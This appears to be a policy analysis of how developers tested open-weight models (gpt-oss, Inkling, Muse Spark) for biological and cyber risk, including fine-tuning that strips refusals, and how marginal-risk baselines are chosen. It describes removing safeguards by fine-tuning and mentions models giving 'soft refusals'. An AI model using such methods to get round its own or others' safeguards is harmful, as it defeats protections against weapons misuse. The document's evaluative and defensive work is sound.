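Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. From the fitted curve, OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. If α were, hypothetically, 0.5, those 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones.

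How reassuring this estimate is depends on the target. Someone searching published software for weaknesses on a private machine can make 367 attempts, as OpenAI concedes for well-resourced attackers, but someone who tries 367 times to break into a company's live network will probably be noticed. The estimate is also crude because it uses a single curve for challenges of very different difficulty, some of which the model may be unable to solve in any number of attempts.

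More recent work on other models is a reason for caution about the small gain. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training open models for cybersecurity, found that success at capture-the-flag challenges depends heavily on how a finished model is trained further. In a separate experiment, its developers trained a 125-billion-parameter version of Qwen, about the size of gpt-oss-120b, on examples of turning a software weakness into a working attack. Its score on that harder task rose from about 13% to 19%. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because the models and tests were different. But the gain is larger than OpenAI got from any of its additional methods, and a team that specialises in hacking might have found a better way to train gpt-oss too.

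### What the data filter did

OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the model. It reused the filter it had built for GPT-4o, which removes material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

To see whether cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training had mattered, OpenAI compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model that was about as good at general science and mathematics but had trained on the full biology datasets. OpenAI removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way as gpt-oss's and gave both models the biology tests. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have fallen behind o4-mini, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

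OpenAI drew some hope from this disappointing result. Since halving the biology data reduced the model's performance so little, an attacker who adds biology data back may gain little. That could be true of general biology, but an attacker who wants to culture a particular pathogen needs more specific information. The comparison did not test the effect of the most dangerous documents, which the filter was supposed to remove altogether. The study lists training on those documents among the changes that might have raised the scores further.

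Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised similar doubts in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*. He expected a good filter to remove enough virology data to lower the model's score on SecureBio's virology test, but saw no sign of a lower score. His best guess was that the filter did very little, though he put the chance of a big effect at 40%. Someone who studies such filters complained in a reply that OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it removed or how sophisticated the filter was.

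The much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* left small models at chance level on some questions about biological threats, while OpenAI's left a large model with most of its biology knowledge intact. Without knowing what OpenAI removed, other developers cannot tell whether model size or filter quality explains the difference. The missing information mattered little to the decision to publish gpt-oss, because OpenAI tested the finished model's abilities directly and did not rely on the filter to show that the model lacked them.

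### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its methods while it could still change them. The reviewers read an early draft, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini, then questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour.

Under the narrow terms of its review, METR could recommend better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, or further tests, as long as OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It is therefore misleading to say that METR reviewed the release, although it did review the method.

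METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on further tests, one of three requests for information, and not the single suggestion about safeguards. According to the model card, all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR's figure of nine may have come from that count of urgent recommendations.

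METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations met. For instance, an early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. In response to other METR recommendations, OpenAI trained the model on planted errors in laboratory procedures, described the attacker more clearly, and reported separate results for the model without refusals. These changes are more reassuring than their number suggests, because they improved the parts of the study that matter most for the conclusion. OpenAI turned down another reviewer's proposal to apply its best-of-several software to every test because it expected little extra gain.

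OpenAI only partly met the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It said it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them.

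This gap weakens the published case considerably, because readers know that the model was below High but not by how much. For an open release, that margin is most of what an outside reader needs to know. Suppose the trained model had scored 41% on ProtocolQA. It would have been one point below the hidden limit if that limit were the median expert's 42%, and 13 points below if it were 54%. OpenAI also describes the 54% inconsistently, as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in the study and as the experts' consensus in the card.

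METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI had asked for one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between the draft and the published study in its discussion of the criteria for High, and OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, but it removed information about the one urgent point that remained open. As a compromise for the future, METR suggests that developers show their current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. This would require little change from OpenAI, which says it already fixes its thresholds in advance.

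### The scope of the conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity "even with robust fine-tuning" that used the company's leading training methods. People are likely to quote that sentence alone. With the conditions from the study and from METR's review added, it could read:

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a near-final checkpoint of the 120b model to comply with unsafe requests and to do as well as possible in biology or hacking. The model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in both areas. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend several million dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI used simple tools and fairly little specialist data, did no further pre-training, and did not put back the documents it had filtered out. It also did not fine-tune the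 model for AI research. The result does not cover organisations with greater resources, or models that they retrain and share.

The amount of data is a more serious limit than the use of a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI says the checkpoint was about as capable as the released model, and the card's separate results give little reason to doubt it. The hacking set had many codebreaking puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws, the kind a serious attacker would most want to find. In biology, a state laboratory might have years of unpublished experimental notes to train on.

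OpenAI left self-improvement out of its adversarial fine-tuning because it thought gpt-oss was far from High and that a little more training would not change this. Ordinary training had already covered many programming and research tasks, so there should have been less capability left to bring out. This argument is plausible, and the cyber result supports it, since further training did little there for the same reason. OpenAI tested the version without refusals on the programming and research tasks, but did not test how fine-tuning for them would change the results. Most results in the card describe the default models unless OpenAI (2025) notes otherwise, and the fine-tuning result does not cover all three categories.

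OpenAI did not adversarially fine-tune the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. It is generally less capable, so its capabilities should fall within those measured for the larger model. But many more people can experiment with gpt-oss-20b, because it runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger model needs an 80-gigabyte chip.

OpenAI's exclusion of better-resourced organisations is the hardest to defend for an open release. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions do not cover this case.

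The assumed attacker can also become stronger without spending more. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that AI coding agents are reducing the skill needed to retrain open biology models, which used to take time and experience in computational biology. The same should be true of language models. The attacker OpenAI assumed in 2025 needed a team that understood reinforcement learning, but a later attacker, who can still get the gpt-oss weights, may be able to leave part of that work to a coding agent.

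### Later tests and criticism

Nobody outside OpenAI can test the trained copies, because the company has not released them. Repeating the training would require OpenAI's private data and methods, or good substitutes for them. But outsiders can easily test the released model, and Meta did so to compare it with one of its own models.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives these scores for gpt-oss-120b on three of SecureBio's tests:

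| Test | Human experts | Released gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 31% | 48% |
| Virology | 22% | 41% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 47% |

The model beat the experts on all three, though its margins of error run from 6 to 9 points. This was the ordinary released version, with its refusals in place and no biology training. Meta's result agrees with OpenAI's finding that harmless-sounding questions reveal much of the model's knowledge without any attack. It also shows that a model can outscore specialists on multiple-choice troubleshooting questions and still be rated below High, meaning OpenAI judges that it gives a novice too little help to make a weapon.

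gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of 40 cybersecurity challenges in CyBench when Meta gave it ten attempts at each, but none of the hardest ones. It did not fully break into any of ten practice machines. These low scores fit OpenAI's findings, but Meta also saw several "soft refusals", in which the model offered general advice about how to solve a challenge without doing the work. OpenAI had reported no refusals on its own cyber tests, though it would have missed soft refusals if it counted only outright ones. Soft refusals probably explain little of OpenAI's result, since removing refusals did not make the copy it had trained for hacking noticeably better. They may have lowered the score in Meta's tests, but Meta did no adversarial fine-tuning, which could have shown whether they did.

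Greenblatt thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low to moderate amount of effort, but that its biology tests did not rule out High capability. He estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would, in retrospect, count as High, and a 35% chance for o3. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with o3, so by his estimate the comparison model may itself have been over the limit. He still tentatively supported the release, mainly because he expected it to help safety research, though he estimated that it might cause around 2,000 deaths through bioterrorism. These are one person's rough guesses, but they show that someone can accept OpenAI's measurements and still reject the conclusion that the model is below High.

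Some replies to his post suggested that the measurements were too high, and others that they were too low. One writer argued that OpenAI had trained the model to score well on popular tests, and that it did worse on private ones and invented too many facts to be dangerous. Meta's private biology tests only partly support this. Among four open models, gpt-oss-120b came first on questions about laboratory knowledge and nearly tied for first on laboratory procedures. That comparison did not include o4-mini or o3, so gpt-oss may still be weaker relative to OpenAI's hosted models than the published tests suggest.

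Another writer, with laboratory experience, objected that such tests miss skills that are hard to put into words, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample. It is therefore uncertain what any of the scores mean for a real attempt. A model might answer every written question and still be unable to help a clumsy novice, or it might score below experts on ProtocolQA but give a novice the one correction they needed. More fine-tuning would not resolve this, because the doubt is about the test. A trial comparing novices doing harmless laboratory work with and without the model would be more informative.

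OpenAI reused the result within three months. In October 2025 it published two more open models, which it had trained from gpt-oss to check whether content follows a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says this training added no biological or cybersecurity data, and concludes that the worst-case study therefore applies to the new models too. Reusing the result was sensible because the form of access was the same, the extra training was in an unrelated skill, and the original test had already allowed for an attacker who trains the model much further. OpenAI does not recommend the new models for ordinary chat, but it still tested how they behave there because it cannot stop people from using open models that way.

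The reasoning would have been weaker if the new training had made the models better at long tasks with tools. Such training might have corrected the faults that held gpt-oss back on the cyber tests, even if it contained no hacking data. Tse and colleagues regard adversarial fine-tuning tests as necessary before any open release, and they want developers to test again after material changes in training data, training methods, tool use or the form of release. By that standard, the absence of new biology and cybersecurity data helps the case, but a short repeat of the hacking tests would have made it more complete.

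## Other open releases and the comparison with models already public

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly to find out whether an attacker could push the model over a fixed threshold. Thinking Machines, which published the weights of two models in July 2026, mainly wanted to know whether those models would give attackers any capability they could not already get from models available for download. A model that adds no new capability can still be dangerous if the models already public are dangerous.

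### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Inkling-Small has 276 billion. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company would release Inkling-Small's weights after testing, and it did so on 30 July.

Staff at Thinking Machines tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. Four outside organisations also got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI worked on weapons and hacking, so that result had one outside check rather than four.

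Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dangerous capability tests. The variants gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and performed about as well as existing open models. The company judged that publishing the weights would probably not add significantly to the risk from open models already public.

Thinking Machines published no scores on the weapons and hacking tests for the released models or the variants. It also didn't say which open models it compared them with on those tests, how often the variants still refused, or how much training the variants had received. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does include refusal scores and many general ability scores. The table gives three of these scores for Inkling and four Chinese open models.

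| Model | Resisting harmful prompts (FORTRESS) | Recalling facts (SimpleQA Verified) | Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 36.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 38.7% | 71.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 38.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 57.0% | 64% |

Of the models compared, Inkling resists harmful prompts best, but this is the wrong measure for judging an open release. Thinking Machines itself writes that nobody should treat refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

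The other two columns are more useful and support the company's conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro recalls more facts than Inkling and resists harmful prompts much less, while GLM 5.2 is far better at the command-line work that hacking requires. So someone planning harm in July 2026 seems to have had better options than Inkling. This evidence is indirect, because recalling ordinary facts is a different skill from rescuing a virus culture.

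Thinking Machines describes the fine-tuning study as an attempt to bring out worst-case capabilities, but by its account the training taught the models only to comply. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking, which added fairly little to its scores. Compliance training alone may therefore have brought Inkling close to its worst case, but nobody has shown that it did.

Testing both Inkling and Inkling-Small was a good decision. OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model, reasoning that the smaller one was generally less capable. That reasoning would have failed for Inkling. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the small model beats the large one on difficult science questions (89.5% to 87.2%) and on a test of using software tools (54.4% to 45.5%), but recalls less than half as many facts (20.6% to 43.9%). A biology result for Inkling might well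 apply to Inkling-Small, but a hacking result might not. The small model is also easier to run, since in compressed form it fits on one of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Inkling needs four.

### Muse Spark, from closed product to open weights

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant and kept the weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that an unprotected version would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" with refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse in place, and released the product.

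Meta stated the conditions of this result unusually well. It did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed a user without access to the weights. The model was available only in Meta's own products, without an API, so Meta postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced experts develop new biological agents. A later deployment would trigger that assessment. Meta also promised more reports if it deployed the model in substantially different contexts.

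In July, Meta widened access by offering Muse Spark 1.1 through an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* treats the API as a conservative upper bound for its other products, which is a sound use of a result from wider access. In August, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of broad access, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported.

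Meta released the weights of Muse Spark itself on 15 October 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. Anyone can download its 816 billion parameters from Hugging Face and several cloud companies, as Chen (2026) also reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Company representative Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

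Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has three short paragraphs on safety. Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and reported that the results showed "strong safeguards". It also evaluated the model for the most severe risks and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta referred readers to the model card and to a full evaluation report that would be "available soon", so the weights were public before the full report was.

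The April rating makes this hard to interpret. Muse Spark's first version was acceptable because of its safeguards, and most of them no longer apply once a model is published. On the day of release, PyTorch shipped fine-tuning software that an attacker could use to undo the additional safety training. So if version 1.2 had the same dangerous knowledge as the first version, stronger refusals could not justify publishing it.

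Meta may have had other grounds. It could have removed dangerous knowledge from the later version, found through closer testing that the April rating was too cautious, or decided that the model added little to what was already public. Each would need different evidence, and Meta does not say in the announcement which, if any, it relied on. It also does not say whether testers trained the model on dangerous subjects, as its earlier framework required before an open release. The framework cited in the announcement has a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and may no longer include that requirement.

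Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark for use on consumer hardware. Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Muse Spark's rating can't justify this one, because it applies only with safeguards on. Glimmer's rating is still plausible, because small models tend to store fewer facts, as Inkling-Small does. But it needs support from tests of Glimmer without its refusals, since many more people can retrain a model of this size.

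### What each developer tested

Neither Inkling nor Muse Spark Open was the strongest open model when it came out. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the best American open model by some margin but places it behind the Chinese leaders. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, one day after Inkling, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection.

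Chinese developers differ widely from one another. On the same FORTRESS test, Thinking Machines measured 86.3% for MiniMax M2.7, a better score than Inkling's, and 32.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open models in several jurisdictions, found that safety practices differed significantly between developers as well as between countries, and that there were no commonly adopted standards.

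The table separates three depths of testing. The last row covers only tests that Thinking Machines, a competitor, ran and published.

| Release | As released | With refusals removed | After training to raise dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in biology and hacking |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, by fine-tuning them to comply | None described |
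| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Rated moderate or lower for chemistry and biology | The rating alone does not show this | The rating alone does not show this |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Yes, and Meta says it met the thresholds | Not specified in the announcement | Not specified in the announcement |
| Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refusals and general ability | Not in the published comparison | Not in the published comparison |

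### Choosing the baseline

A claim about marginal risk needs a baseline, which is the most an attacker could achieve without the new release. Let B be the best score an attacker with a given budget can reach using what is already available, and N the best score the same attacker can reach with the new model. The new model adds nothing on that test unless N is higher than B, in which case the developer has to justify the gain, N − B.

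The result depends heavily on what the baseline B includes. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so its baseline does not change as new models are released. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the open models of mid-2026. A model could easily give a novice much more help than the tools of 2021 but no more than the open models of 2026, in which case it would fail the first comparison and pass the second.

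Hosted models belong in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get harmful help from them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in virology with refusals excluded, but OpenAI's filters stop ordinary users from reaching most of that ability. A developer that put the full 61% into its baseline could publish a model that scored 60% and claim it added nothing, even though the release would give everyone an ability that OpenAI keeps behind safeguards. OpenAI can also repair or withdraw its model if someone finds a way round the filters. For both reasons, Thinking Machines was right to compare Inkling with other open models.

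The baseline also has to be a model that the attacker in question can use. Uncompressed, Inkling needs at least two terabytes of memory on specialised chips. Muse Spark Open is only a little smaller, but Meta worked with Apple's software to make it run on two desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, and calls it the first model of its class to do so. If an equally capable model already existed but needed a data centre, Muse Spark Open would add nothing for a government laboratory, but it could add a lot for someone who wants to work at home, where no hosting company can see the requests.

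Thinking Machines recognised this problem. It wrote that failing to advance the dangerous capability frontier is "important but not sufficient", and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that they would not meaningfully do so, because comparable or stronger models were already available to download. That reasoning covers capability well but is less complete on sound. In its card for Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines gives audio scores for only one open model from another developer, MiMo V2.5, and Inkling beats it on all three tests (by 56.6% to 30.4% on one of them). A developer could directly test whether sound makes harmful abilities easier to use by having novices do harmless laboratory work with a model they can talk to and with one that only reads text.

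### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 38 on the invented biology test after an attack, and the threshold is 50. Four developers have the same rule, which lets each publish a model if it scores no more than three points above the best model already public.

| Release | Score after attack | Gain over the best public model | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 38 | | |
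| Developer A | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| Developer B | 44 | 3 | 6 |
| Developer C | 47 | 3 | 9 |
| Developer D | 50 | 3 | 12 |

Every developer follows the rule, yet the fourth release reaches the threshold because each release raises the baseline for the next. If the developers had measured every model against the original baseline of 38, B would have failed with a gain of six points. If they had also kept the fixed threshold, D would have failed.

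A fixed baseline, though, gives a poor estimate of what C's release would change, because it leaves out B's model, which is already public and which C cannot withdraw. Developers should therefore report both the gain over the best public model and the gain since a fixed date. The first helps a developer decide on a single release, and the second lets regulators and other developers see the cumulative effect of successive releases.

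Sampling error can hide such steps. On a test with 100 questions and scores near 45%, two models could differ by up to about 14 points before the gap was statistically significant, if the errors were independent. With 1,000 questions the margin is about four points, still more than each step in the example. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin. If a developer calls its model "comparable" to existing ones without giving scores, readers cannot tell whether it found no gain or ran a test too small to detect one. A better rule would set the largest gain the developer would accept and require evidence that the true gain is smaller.

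Meta's measurements suggest that real steps can be larger than three points. In April 2026, Meta reported that the first version of Muse Spark scored 49.7% in virology, 55.7% on human pathogens and 54.4% in molecular biology, between seven and nine points above Meta's own results for the released gpt-oss-120b. Meta may have used different settings for the two models, and other developers published strong models between August 2025 and October 2026. The step from the best open model of October to Muse Spark Open was therefore probably smaller, and may have been zero. But that last step alone does not show how much open models had improved in a little over a year.

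Developers can also use open models to build later ones. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training, which makes it more plausible that Inkling would resemble a model already in the baseline. An open release can also add to risk later, through models that other developers build with its help, even if it adds none on the day it comes out. A comparison of test scores at release does not measure this later risk.

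### Comparing models that received different treatment

Marginal risk is a difference between two scores, so an error in either one matters. Developers know much more about their own model than about competing models. A new model might refuse many questions while an older open model refuses few.

| Model | Score as released | Score with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 55 |
| Older public model | 45 | 48 |

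As released, the new model scores 15 points lower than its rival and seems to add nothing. With refusals removed from both, it scores seven points higher. A developer that removed refusals only from its own model would find a gain of ten points, which overstates the risk.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for biology and hacking with other open models that had not received the same training. It concluded that gpt-oss "may marginally increase" biological capabilities. Equal training would probably have raised the other models' scores and reduced the gain, so the comparison erred on the side of caution. That is the better error to make before an irreversible decision, though it could also lead a developer to withhold a harmless model.

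Comparing the models only as released could easily have led to the opposite error with Inkling. It resisted harmful prompts better than all four Chinese models in the first table, so its refusals could have hidden a real lead in knowledge. Thinking Machines avoided this by testing variants of Inkling that complied. The company doesn't say whether it also removed the rivals' refusals, but if it didn't, its comparison was cautious too.

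Some of the figures in Meta's April report are harder to use. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the difficult steps of acquiring, making and delivering weapons. Two of the open models scored zero on chemical threats but 62% and 33% on carrying out an attack. They may have lacked the relevant chemistry knowledge or refused to answer, and the summary doesn't include their refusal rates. If they refused, using the zeros as a baseline would exaggerate what Muse Spark adds, because an attacker could remove the open models' refusals.

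The third open model scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3% to 50.0%), the same on carrying out an attack (92.0%), and lower on chemical threats (53.3% to 66.7%). By a marginal risk standard, which counts only the risk a model adds to what is already public, Muse Spark added little except in chemistry. Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk, so in April it did not treat an open model of similar strength as a reason to lower the rating.

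Removing the refusals from a rival's model takes little effort. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models altered to remove every safeguard. A tester can download one and check that it has kept its general ability. Attackers can download the same versions, so the baseline should include them anyway.

Training a rival model in virology or hacking takes a lot of work, since the tester has to repeat the whole study on it. One outside evaluator could do this for the leading open models every few months and publish the scores. Developers would then share a common baseline and couldn't choose a weak rival for comparison.

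### When an equal model is already public

A strong reply to the concern about baselines is that withholding a new model protects nobody if attackers can already download one that is just as good. It also denies the new model to researchers, small companies and people who defend computer systems. Thinking Machines adds that defenders already have to contend with models at or above Inkling's level.

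The reply is correct when the two models are equally useful to an attacker and the public one can no longer be withdrawn. Lambert's count of Chinese models suggests this is quite likely for many Western releases. Suppose a developer has a model that is weaker than Kimi K3 in every dangerous subject, just as easy to attack, and no easier to run. Refusing to publish it would give up real benefits for almost no gain in safety.

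Two models with equal scores may still differ in which dangerous tasks they can complete. Suppose a public model and a new one each complete 50 of 100 tasks, but only 40 of those tasks are the same. An attacker who has both, and can tell which answers work, can complete 60, ten more than with the public model alone. Developers can check for this by comparing results task by task. They should pay most attention to steps that no public model can yet help with, because a single missing step may be enough to stop an attack.

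The reply is also much weaker before the rival model is public. Even if a developer correctly expects a competitor to publish a similar model in three months, waiting would give software companies that time to find and fix weaknesses with the help of hosted models. Thinking Machines makes this argument for staged access, noting that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. If every developer published early because it expected the others to, they could together cause the releases that each had treated as inevitable.

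Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* defends wide access on different grounds, treating a balance of power as the foundation of safety. On this view, keeping powerful AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous. Someone who accepts that might publish a model even if it added some risk of misuse. The argument addresses whether that risk is worth taking, but it can't replace measuring how large the risk is.

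OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

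These conditions answer several of the objections. OpenAI cannot act on a release it only expects. Public acknowledgement makes each step visible, so outsiders can add them up. And if every developer had to stay more protective than the one before, a single careless release would not lower the others' protections all the way to its own level.

The condition about staying more protective is easy to meet with a hosted model, because OpenAI could drop one filter and still have better protection than a rival whose weights are public. It is much harder to meet with open weights. If both developers publish, attackers can remove both models' refusals, and neither developer can monitor how its model is used. OpenAI would need a protection that still works after publication, such as strict filtering of the training data, and evidence that it holds up better than the rival's. On a strict reading, then,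 a rival's reckless release could justify looser filters on OpenAI's API much more easily than it could justify publishing the weights of a model with High capability.
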